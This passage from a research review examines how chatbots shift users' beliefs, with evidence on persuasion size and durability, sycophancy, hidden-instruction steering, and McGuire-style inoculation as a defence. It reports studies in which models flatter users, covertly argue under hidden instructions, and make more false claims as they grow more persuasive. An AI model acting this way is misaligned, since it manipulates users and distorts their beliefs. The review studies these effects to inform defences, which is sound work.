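# Prebunking and inoculation as defences against unintended AI persuasion

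## What unintended AI persuasion is and how belief change is measured

Unintended AI persuasion is a change in a user's beliefs or attitudes that an AI system causes without its developer, its deployer or the user intending it. The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer makes it available to users and is often a second company that gives the model its own instructions. These systems are mostly chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn to write replies from huge amounts of text. People use them to look up facts, draft messages and get advice, and some of what they read changes their minds.

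Prebunking is any correction, warning or training that a person gets before meeting a misleading message. Inoculation is a form of prebunking that warns people of an attempt to persuade them, presents a weakened version of the argument and refutes it. Researchers have begun to test these defences against chatbots, but most of their trials use chatbots instructed to persuade. Applying the results to unintended influence therefore requires an inference, and how sound it is depends on how researchers define and measure persuasion.

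### Beliefs, attitudes, persuasion and manipulation

A belief is something a person takes to be true, such as that astronauts never landed on the Moon. An attitude is an evaluation, such as support for denser housing or dislike of a candidate. Facts can show a belief to be false, so a defence that keeps a false belief from forming clearly does some good. It is harder to say whether a defence does good when it keeps someone from changing their mind on housing. Beliefs and attitudes may also respond differently to the same defence. Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested warnings on political attitudes in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, and caution that the results may differ for factual beliefs such as conspiracy theories.

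*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion broadly as influence that shapes a belief or action and that a person could in theory resist. This covers both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. Real conversations mix the two. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence on exercise and shame the client's body in the same session. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" more narrowly, to mean giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. The wider definition fits chatbots better, since an ordinary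 answer can consist of true statements and still favour one side.

Definitions of AI persuasion and manipulation differ on whether they require intent. El-Sayed and colleagues (2024) define persuasive outputs by their likely effect on the reader, regardless of anyone's purpose, and note that chatbots can persuade without being designed to. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) builds on that work but describes manipulation as "deliberately" subverting honesty and autonomy, which makes unintended manipulation close to a contradiction in terms. The 2024 definition seems better for this report, because a selective summary misleads its reader just as much when nobody planned the selection.

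El-Sayed and colleagues also separate process harm, the damage that manipulation does to a person's reasoning, from outcome harm, the damage that follows from the new belief or action. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm too. For example, good arguments for a nutritious meal can still put an allergic child in hospital. Akbulut and colleagues measured process and outcome separately in nine studies with 10,101 participants and found that the frequency of a model's manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people's beliefs or behaviour changed. Teaching users to spot manipulative cues may therefore not protect them, because other features of the conversation may be what persuades them.

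### Four cases, by who intends the influence

A voter might ask a campaign's chatbot about a candidate's tax plan and get an argument for voting for that candidate. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, describe such systems as becoming available to campaigns. The campaign intends this persuasion, which is usually overt, meaning that it openly argues for a position.

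Persuasion is harder to notice when it comes from a deployer's hidden instructions. For example, a user asks a chatbot for help managing their money, and it follows instructions to nudge them towards high-risk choices without revealing that agenda. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built such a chatbot for an experiment in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. This persuasion is covert because it steers the user during a task that appears to be about something else. It is also intended, though the user has no way of knowing that.

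The third case is a slant that training leaves in a model. For example, a student might ask for a summary of the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and get an accurate account with a faint political tilt. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, gave 1,912 Americans summaries of that strike and of student protests in 1968, either from Wikipedia or from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Readers of GPT-4o's default summaries gave answers 0.1 points more liberal on a five-point scale than Wikipedia readers did. The effect is small, and no group showed a clear difference when the researchers split readers by ideology. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports that models also shifted the stance of people's posts while polishing them, even when told to preserve the meaning. Users have little chance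 of noticing such slants. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes models that attach caveats to one side's ideas or scrutinise them harder. Each choice is defensible, and the pattern shows only across many answers.

The last kind of unintended persuasion is agreement with whatever the user already thinks, which researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that is likely to say yes whether you ask if movies are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports research in which models were 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the user's existing view. Sycophancy comes partly from training on human ratings, since people rate agreeable answers well. Over many conversations,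 it could produce belief drift, a gradual change in a person's beliefs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) shows this in simulations, where even perfectly rational users can spiral into false beliefs, though less often if they know that the chatbot may be sycophantic.

The training slant and the agreement with users count as unintended persuasion, but the campaign and the hidden instruction do not. But a slant that a developer trains into a model on purpose is intended influence, however innocent the answers look. A developer that rewards agreeable answers to keep its customers intends the flattery, though any change in belief is still a side effect. The two unintended cases also overlap. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked models which answer an unidentified questioner wanted to hear. On the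 most partisan survey questions, the models named the answer typical of Democrats 75 percent of the time and the one typical of Republicans 11 percent of the time. Some of what looks like a fixed political slant may therefore be agreement with an imagined user.

### The standard experiment

Researchers measure chatbot persuasion in much the same way across the field. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran one of the largest such studies, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant first rated their agreement with three statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to talk to a model instructed to persuade them or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations lasted two to ten turns, seven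 on average, and took about nine minutes. Afterwards everyone rated their agreement again on the same scale. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, and the first ratings make that estimate more precise.

The choice of control group determines which effect an experiment measures. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), control participants chatted with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling or antibiotics, so the comparison excludes any effect of merely talking to an AI. Akbulut and colleagues instead gave their control group information cards that favoured one side. Their results therefore show the effect of a conversation beyond that of one-sided cards, and understate the total effect of persuasion.

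Studies also differ in what they measure. Smith and colleagues asked people to rate how true a statement was and then, on a second scale, how confident they were in that answer. The second rating comes closer to measuring certainty, which can rise without the belief changing. Other researchers add a measure of behaviour, such as a donation, because a person may give a different rating without acting differently.

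In tests of a defence, every participant talks to the persuading chatbot, and researchers randomly assign some of them to receive the defence. The control group here is the people who have the conversation without the defence. The benefit of the defence is the difference in how much the two groups' beliefs shift.

If the control group moves 12 points towards the chatbot's position and the group with the defence moves 6, the defence has reduced the shift by 6 points, or 50 percent. Researchers can also express the reduction in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual results spread around their average. If people's shifts have a standard deviation of 24 points, the same reduction is 6 divided by 24, or 0.25 standard deviations. Papers often report this figure as Cohen's *d*, which allows rough comparisons between studies with different scales. In Smith and colleagues' experiment,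 the control group moved 15.30 points and the group with an interface that flagged manipulative tactics moved 3.30. The reduction was 12 points, or 78 percent, with a *d* of 0.50.

The same result can look larger or smaller depending on the units. Shu and colleagues' effect of 0.1 points on a five-point scale is a *d* of 0.14, or about 2.5 points if the scale is converted to run from 0 to 100. Percentages are the easiest to misread because they don't show how much attitudes changed without the intervention. Orchinik and Rand's warnings cut attitude change by 48 percent when they pooled their results as percentages, but by 2.06 points on a 100-point scale when they pooled the same experiments as points.

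### Why a before-and-after change is not an effect

People's answers change even when nobody persuades them. Someone who answers 90 today may be feeling unusually sure, and their next answer will tend to be lower, an effect known as regression to the mean. This is a particular problem in persuasion research because many experiments, including Orchinik and Rand's, have the chatbot argue against the participant's starting position, so people who begin near either end of the scale would drift towards the chatbot's side anyway. Writing down one's reasons can also prompt second thoughts, and some participants guess what the researchers hope to see. Orchinik and Rand therefore caution that their overall before-and-after changes are not clean estimates of persuasion, though comparing warned and unwarned people does give a clean estimate of the warning's effect.

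If 4 of the 12 points in the worked example were drift that would have happened without any conversation, persuasion accounts for 8 points in the control group and 2 in the group with the defence. The true reduction is then 75 percent. The 6-point difference stays the same because the drift affects both groups equally. Differences in points between randomly assigned groups are therefore more reliable than the percentage reductions that authors often report in abstracts.

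Whether sycophantic AI appears to polarise people can depend on what it is compared with. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions on matters such as investing and charitable giving. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one, or neither. The ordinary chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The more sycophantic chatbot left people who leaned opposite ways further apart than the ordinary one did. But compared with no chat, the ordinary chatbot brought them 0.22 standard deviations closer together, and even the more sycophantic one did not drive them apart, apparently because the arguments it supplied outweighed its flattery.

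*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that brief chats with sycophantic bots made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no such effect in that research; the shifts came from models pushed towards agreement or disagreement. Standard models matter most for unintended influence, and on this evidence a single conversation with one is less worrying than the headline results suggest. Neither project tracked people over months of use, which is when drift would show.

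*Just the Facts* (2026) gives some reason to think that the effect found in experiments with chatbots instructed to persuade also occurs when nobody intends it. Its experiment took an AI that talked people out of conspiracy beliefs and removed the instruction to persuade, but still let the AI offer facts and counterarguments. Belief fell by 11.62 points, with no detectable loss compared with the version told to persuade. The comparison between versions is stronger evidence than the 11.62-point fall, which is a before-and-after figure. The comparison suggests that one-sided facts can change people's beliefs without any persuasive aim, at least where the facts really do favour one side.

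Defences against intended persuasion may work less well against unintended persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people a chatbot's persuasive purpose cut its effect by 6.83 points and made them more aware that someone had tried to persuade them, but an unintended slant has no purpose to disclose. The study also required participants to chat for at least two rounds, whereas real voters could ignore a campaign's chatbot. This forced exposure is probably a smaller distortion for unintended influence than for campaigns, because people who ask a chatbot for a history summary have already given it their attention.

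### The case for inoculating users

The argument that inoculation offers users a workable defence comes down to five claims.

1. AI moves beliefs enough to matter. For unintended influence, the evidence has to come from default answers and ordinary use, where single shifts are likely to be small and any serious harm would have to build up.
2. Inoculation builds resistance to persuasion. Psychologists can test this without any AI at all.
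3. That resistance works against AI. A chatbot can answer a user's objections as they arise, which an advert or a leaflet cannot do, and an unintended slant gives the user no obvious attack to resist.
4. The resistance lasts. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day needs protection for months, or repeat doses that they will actually take.
5. Inoculation can reach large numbers of people without harming their judgement. Even among the persuading models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 81 percent of factual claims rated as accurate, so a defence that taught people to reject whatever a chatbot told them would cost them a good deal of true information.

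## How far chatbots move people's beliefs

In experiments, a roughly ten-minute conversation with a chatbot instructed to persuade typically moves people's political attitudes by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Most of that shift fades within months. When researchers had a chatbot argue covertly during eight weeks of everyday use, attitudes hardly moved. All these chatbots were instructed to persuade, so the reasons for the effects are more useful than their sizes for understanding unintended persuasion.

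### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 British political issues. A conversation moved attitudes by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed. Some participants instead read a 200-word persuasive message written by a model. Conversation was 41 percent more persuasive than a message for GPT-4o, and 52 percent more persuasive for the later GPT-4.5. The conversations also took longer and contained more material, which may account for part of the difference.

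Bigger models were somewhat more persuasive, with a gain of 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, could matter more. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, although they were probably the same size. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed. If the company was aiming for something other than persuasion, such as fuller answers, an ordinary product update can make a model more persuasive by accident.

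The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive. They trained a second model to predict how much a reply would shift a person's opinion, had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn, and sent the one with the largest predicted shift. This added 2.32 points for two of Meta's open models, but only about 0.6 points for commercial ones. The smaller Meta model went from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training models to copy the most successful earlier conversations had no clear effect.

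The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. The researchers compared eight strategies, including storytelling and moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values. The most successful strategy, telling the model to supply facts and evidence, moved attitudes by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing did worse than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Personalising the models, by giving them a person's earlier answers or training them on people's demographic and political details, added only 0.43 points on average and never more than 1.

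Strategies that produced more information-dense conversations persuaded more people. The researchers measured information density as the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, and each extra claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasion across all the experimental conditions. The evidence is partly correlational, because the researchers randomised the instructions and not the number of claims. A model told to give facts may also change its tone or structure. But the same pattern held for prompting and for post-training.

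When the AI made more claims, it also made more false ones. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62 percent of the time when it was told to use information and 78 percent of the time under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, the AI made 22 claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to be what made it persuasive, though. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy didn't help much either. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, likewise found that accuracy gave no consistent advantage when chatbots argued for or against conspiracy theories.

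Some of this also applies to unintended influence. Chatbots answer ordinary questions with a lot of facts too, and *Just the Facts* suggested that facts can persuade even when the chatbot hasn't been told to persuade. But an ordinary answer may not favour a side. Twenty claims split evenly between two sides should roughly cancel out, so answers full of facts will move people only to the extent that the selection favours one side. GPT-4o's history summaries, for example, leaned slightly to one side and had a similarly small effect.

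### Chatbots against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited skilled persuaders and paid them to win, because a chatbot that beats an average survey participant may only be beating someone with no skill or motivation. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants then had a text conversation with either a human or an AI, without being told which.

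| Persuaders | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked and read what the AI would have written in their place. They made 54 percent more factual claims afterwards, but their improvement in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance.

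The AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when researchers held it to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' replies. The debaters had written about 54 words per reply and taken a minute and a half over each one, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under the limit, the AI's factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them. The limit changed length and speed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects, but it does make charm or clever psychology an unlikely explanation for the AI's lead.

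We also don't know why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its contents. Refuting one argument in advance would help if that argument accounts for most of the persuasion, but much less if people are responding to the length of the list. Participants' judgements of whether the persuader had lied or made things up also had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false.

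Chatbots give long, instant replies full of facts by default, so the main source of the AI's advantage is present in ordinary use. But in the experiment, every model was instructed to use that capacity to argue for one side.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 people and also found the models more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. This variation is a reason not to assume that all models have the same unintended influence.

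Chatbots can also change behaviour. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised donations by 21 pence over a neutral chat, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised them by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports a 19.7-point rise in petition signing, but no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour. A shift on an attitude scale is therefore a poor guide to what someone will do. In both studies the AI asked for a specific action, which a slanted answer to a factual question doesn't do.

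### How much of the effect lasts

When Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) contacted participants again after a month, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's original effect remained. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that AI conversations reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, but did not increase it.

The longest follow-up comes from Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, who surveyed 2,782 of their participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14 percent of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when participants received a new bonus about four and a half months later.

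These follow-ups suggest that the effect fades quickly at first and then slowly. If 40 percent survived each month, only 1 percent would be left after five months. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different models and issues, but even a small lasting effect would matter a great deal for belief drift. Suppose someone has one conversation a month and each moves them 1 point in the same direction. If 40 percent of the accumulated shift survives each month, the total never exceeds about 1.7 points (1 / (1 − 0.4)). If 14 percent of every shift is permanent, five years of monthly conversations add up to a lasting shift of 8.4 points (60 × 0.14).

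The second figure assumes that the sixtieth conversation adds as much as the first, which seems unlikely, since people run out of new arguments to hear and their beliefs can shift only so far. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say future research should test repeated conversations. Their follow-up measured the effect that remained after one set of experimental conversations, and did not directly test people who talk to a chatbot every day.

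### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested chatbots in conditions much closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second and third groups used an unmodified chatbot, and the third then had one openly persuasive conversation.

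Eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

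To be persuaded, a person has to receive a message and then accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) account for both steps when they estimate the cost of winning over voters in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Survey experiments pay people to receive the message, so they mostly measure acceptance. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this limit in their own results, saying it is unclear whether people would keep up long, demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey. Simon also thinks it may be hard to turn persuasive ability into real influence. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuasion, we should be seeing it work by now, and we aren't.

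Tadepalli's argument probably holds best for campaigns, which, unlike an unintended slant, first have to win people's attention. People who run campaigns also look for evidence that they worked, but few people are looking for a gradual drift that nobody planned, and it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in opinion.

The experiment's overt and covert conditions also differ in more than whether the chatbot was open about its aim. Everyone in the overt group discussed the policy, while people in the covert group discussed it only if it happened to come up, so the meaning of the covert result depends on how often it did. If one person in ten raised the topic and the chatbot had no effect on the rest, the effect on those who raised it would be 0.034 / 0.1, or 0.34 standard deviations, almost the same as for the overt conversation. Covert argument would then be powerful, and most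 people would have been unaffected only because they never mentioned the subject. If everyone discussed the policy every week, the same average would mean that covert argument has very little effect.

Other evidence suggests that exposure matters a good deal. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, where every participant had to read the text, a single default summary of a historical event moved opinions by 0.14 standard deviations, four times as much as the eight weeks of covert argument. But people probably hold opinions about a strike in 1919 less firmly than opinions about current economic policy, so the topic may explain some of the difference.

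Timing could also exaggerate the contrast. The overt conversation came after the period of ordinary use, so its effect had less time to fade than the effects of arguments from the first weeks. If it faded at the rates in the earlier follow-ups, 0.36 standard deviations would shrink to about 0.14 after a month and 0.05 after five to ten months. Those effects would be about four times and one and a half times as large as 0.034, rather than ten times.

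The covert effect is also hard to estimate precisely with a sample this size. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of around 0.085 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would shrink that margin, but the true effect could well be zero or twice the estimate.

The inference is reasonable for the risk that persuasive chatbots will swing public opinion on a political issue. For unintended persuasion, the experiment is most useful as a reason not to multiply a laboratory effect by the number of chatbot users. It tested a deliberate attempt to change minds on one policy, whereas a chatbot's default slant would probably be weaker on any one topic but affect many more topics.

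### When a small average effect would matter

A shift of 1 percentage point across a whole electorate turns a 50–50 vote into 51–49, which is enough to decide a close election. An unintended slant could cause such a shift only if several conditions were met.

To shift average opinion, a chatbot's slant would have to push most people the same way. The covert chatbot argued against whatever each person already believed, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions. In an evenly divided population, those shifts would cancel out. A slant from training could push everyone in one direction. A chatbot that agreed with its users would instead reinforce both camps' views. This could move people further apart while leaving average opinion unchanged, so a study that measured only the average effect would miss the change.

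The slant would also have to reach enough people. If a third of voters used the chatbot and it moved them by 1 point, overall support would change by a third of a point. Rival chatbots with different slants, news coverage and conversations with friends would reduce this further. Reach also depends on what people use chatbots for. Someone who never asks about tariffs won't pick up a chatbot's slant on them, although writing assistants that suggest slanted wording may expose people to a view even when they haven't asked for information.

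Finally, the shifts would have to add up faster than they fade, either over repeated conversations on one issue or across many issues. A nudge of 1 point on each of fifty policies would be undetectable on any one of them, but if the nudges all leaned the same way, they could change which party a person felt closest to. Nobody has shown that this happens. Testing it would take a long experiment that measured many attitudes and compared people who used chatbots with different slants.

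### Assistants that are consistently wrong

People might learn through repeated use to discount a chatbot that keeps misleading them, which could limit the damage. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5. The researchers had instructed it to argue for an assigned answer and allowed it to give false information. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer. After each conversation, the students learned which answer was right.

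With this feedback, the assistant's record affected how often students switched to its answer. In the fifth conversation, they switched 95 percent of the time if the assistant had always been right and 61 percent of the time if it had always been wrong. The assistant still had considerable influence after four errors in a row, although the students had felt unsure about these questions.

A second experiment with 128 students removed the feedback, and the difference almost disappeared. The always-right assistant persuaded 90 percent of students and moved their confidence towards its answer by 46 points on a 100-point scale. The always-wrong assistant persuaded 89 percent and moved their confidence by 45 points.

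The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test. Each student's last question was now the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 percent on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer.

| Assistant's record | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant talked nearly half of the students out of an answer they knew well. It appeared more persuasive than the always-right assistant, but the difference may be due to chance. Fewer than one in five students switched without feedback when they saw only a one-line message naming the assistant's answer, so much of the effect came from the conversation.

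The students noticed some of the errors. In the second experiment, without feedback, they rated the always-wrong assistant as incorrect more often than the always-right one. In the first conversation of the first two experiments, they accepted correct answers 84 percent of the time and false ones 57 percent. But rejecting a false claim in one conversation did not make them warier in the next. Their trust started high and fell only when they had clear evidence of error.

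Every student in these two experiments had also read a message saying that the advisor might not always be correct and that they should think critically. Many chatbots carry a similar notice. Neither experiment included a group that did not see the message, so we can't tell how much it helped, but it plainly wasn't enough.

The assistants were following instructions to mislead, and no ordinary chatbot is wrong every time. A model that makes honest mistakes might also back down sooner when a user objects. But the students could not reliably tell deception from error. Even with feedback, they rated the two explanations for the assistant's mistakes as about equally likely. The finding about feedback probably applies to everyday use, where people seldom get any. A person who takes bad career advice may never find out that it was bad, and most political questions have no agreed answer. The size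 of the effect may differ, though, because people may defend a political view harder than an answer to a physics puzzle.

In all four experiments, people who were more confident in their original answer were harder to persuade. Students who scored high on need for cognition, a tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, resisted best, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. A plausible explanation for the students' resistance is that people who enjoy thinking a problem through check the assistant's reasoning instead of judging how convincing it sounds. But the link between need for cognition and resistance is a correlation, so it doesn't show that encouraging other people to think harder would protect them equally well.

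Many people may not argue back with a chatbot because they see no point. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people had said that an AI's position was fixed or that it couldn't really hold an opinion.

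Jones and colleagues found some evidence to the contrary. In their fourth experiment, about half of the participants who talked to a human advisor mistook the advisor for an AI, and they were persuaded about as often as the others. That comparison is weaker because the researchers did not assign participants' beliefs about the advisor. If Tomaino is right, giving people counterarguments will protect them from a chatbot only if they make the effort to use them.

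## How inoculation builds resistance to an argument

Experiments since the early 1960s suggest that inoculation works well against the arguments it refuted in advance and less reliably against new ones. That is a problem with chatbots, which can keep producing new arguments. Most of the experiments also used essays written to change people's minds, so their results may not apply to conversations or to a slant that nobody intended.

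### McGuire's experiments on truisms

The psychologist William McGuire started from the idea that people mostly protect their beliefs by avoiding arguments against them. They stay confident but get no practice in defending what they believe, so a strong attack can easily succeed. McGuire compared them to people raised in a germ-free environment, who have never built up resistance. More arguments for the belief should do little for them, because it already seems obvious, but a weakened attack should do more, because it shows them that the belief needs defending.

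Inoculation applies best to truisms, which are beliefs that nearly everyone in a society holds and hardly anyone questions. McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, used four truisms about health: that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal, that everyone should see a doctor once a year, that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray for tuberculosis, and that penicillin had greatly benefited mankind.

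The 168 participants, all psychology students, read messages of about 600 words each. A supportive defence gave two arguments for the belief. A refutational defence raised two arguments against it and explained what was wrong with them. For example, one message on yearly check-ups answered the objections that they would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation. Students then read a detailed attack on the belief, based on either the two counterarguments they had already seen refuted or two new ones. At the end, they rated their beliefs on a 15-point scale.

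Without any messages, the average rating was 12.44. An attack with no defence cut it by 2.50 points, to 9.94. The table's last column gives the share of that drop each defence prevented.

| What students read before the attack | Belief after the attack | Drop prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.94 | – |
| Supportive arguments only | 10.54 | 24% |
| Refutation of the same arguments | 12.16 | 89% |
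| Refutation of different arguments | 9.96 | 1% |
| Supportive arguments and refutation of the same arguments | 11.51 | 63% |
| Supportive arguments and refutation of different arguments | 11.25 | 52% |

Refuting an argument in advance almost cancelled its effect but gave no protection against a different argument. Supportive arguments alone helped so little that the benefit could have been due to chance. But using both defences together prevented about half of the drop in belief, even when the attacking argument had not been refuted in advance. McGuire proposed that the refutation showed students their belief was vulnerable, which gave them a reason to take the supportive arguments seriously.

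McGuire also measured students' beliefs when no attack followed the defence. Students who had read only supportive arguments held the belief most strongly, at 13.48, although this defence gave them little protection against attacks. Therefore, how strongly people agree with a belief after an inoculation is a poor guide to whether they can resist an attack on it.

In two earlier studies, refutations had protected people well against new arguments. Those studies left two days or a week between the defence and the attack, whereas in this one the attack followed immediately. McGuire suggested that people need time to think of their own reasons for a belief they have never had to defend. That would explain the difference, but he proposed it after seeing the results, and the experiment didn't test it.

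Some students read the defence after the attack instead of before it, and it worked just as well. When it refuted the same arguments, their average belief was 12.31, compared with 12.16 for students who had read it first. So the content of the refutation seems to have mattered more than its timing, at least within a single session. This is a problem for prebunking, because a correction given after a conversation can answer the arguments the chatbot made, while whoever writes a prebunk has to guess them. Prebunking has the advantage that nobody has to notice that the chatbot has misled the user.

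McGuire's students thought they were taking a test of analytic thinking, in which they had to underline the most important clause in each paragraph. Like someone who turns to a chatbot only for information, they were not expecting persuasion. But the attacks they read were explicit arguments that the belief was wrong, so it was obvious when a defence was needed. A chatbot's summary may be slanted towards a view that is never stated.

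McGuire doubted that the results would hold for controversial issues, which include most political questions. People who know that others disagree with them already have a reason to collect supporting arguments, so a supportive defence might work better for them. They might avoid refutations that remind them of the other side's case. McGuire also warned against applying the results to situations where people choose what to read, as chatbot users do.

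### Threat and refutational preemption

Researchers now describe an inoculation as having two parts, threat and refutational preemption. Threat is the realisation that a belief is open to attack, which is supposed to motivate people to defend it. Refutational preemption presents a weakened counterargument and answers it, which gives people material for a defence and an example of how to use it. In *Sixty Years Later*, Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023) explain that threat can come from an explicit forewarning or from the surprise of meeting a counterargument.

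McGuire's results fit this account. The students who read only supportive arguments had material to defend their belief but no motive to use it. Those who read a refutation of different arguments had a motive, but they had no material to use against the new attack and no time to think of any. Only the students who got both defences had much protection against new arguments.

In McGuire's theory, threat is the realisation that a belief is vulnerable, which motivates people to defend it. Threat doesn't require deliberate persuasion, since a chatbot's accidental slant can expose a vulnerable belief as well as propaganda can. Inoculation therefore has an advantage over intent disclosure, which tells users what an AI system has been instructed to persuade them of, because inoculation can work even when nobody intends to persuade them.

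In passive inoculation, people read or watch someone else's refutation, while in active inoculation they produce their own, for example by writing an essay or playing a game. The first inoculation experiment, by McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis, included both reading and writing versions. Fransen and colleagues describe the results of the two versions as the same, although it seems natural to expect practice to help more.

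Inoculations can also be issue-specific or technique-based. An issue-specific inoculation, such as McGuire's, answers particular arguments about one subject. A technique-based inoculation teaches people to recognise a misleading method, such as presenting people without relevant expertise as experts, in arguments about any subject. Both types can be active or passive.

Fransen and colleagues argue that issue-specific and technique-based inoculation work through different processes. Issue-specific inoculation prompts people to think of reasons for their own view, which strengthens it. Technique-based inoculation helps people recognise that a message is misleading, but they can still be influenced by a message they know is misleading. Showing that people can spot misleading techniques is therefore weaker evidence of protection than showing that their beliefs survive an attack.

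### An inoculation for a one-sided answer

Suppose that a city plans to charge drivers £10 a day to enter the centre. A resident who supports the plan asks a chatbot what it would mean for people on low incomes. The chatbot replies with a list of drawbacks, all of them true, and leaves out the benefits. Nobody told it to oppose the charge. An issue-specific inoculation that the resident reads beforehand might go like this:

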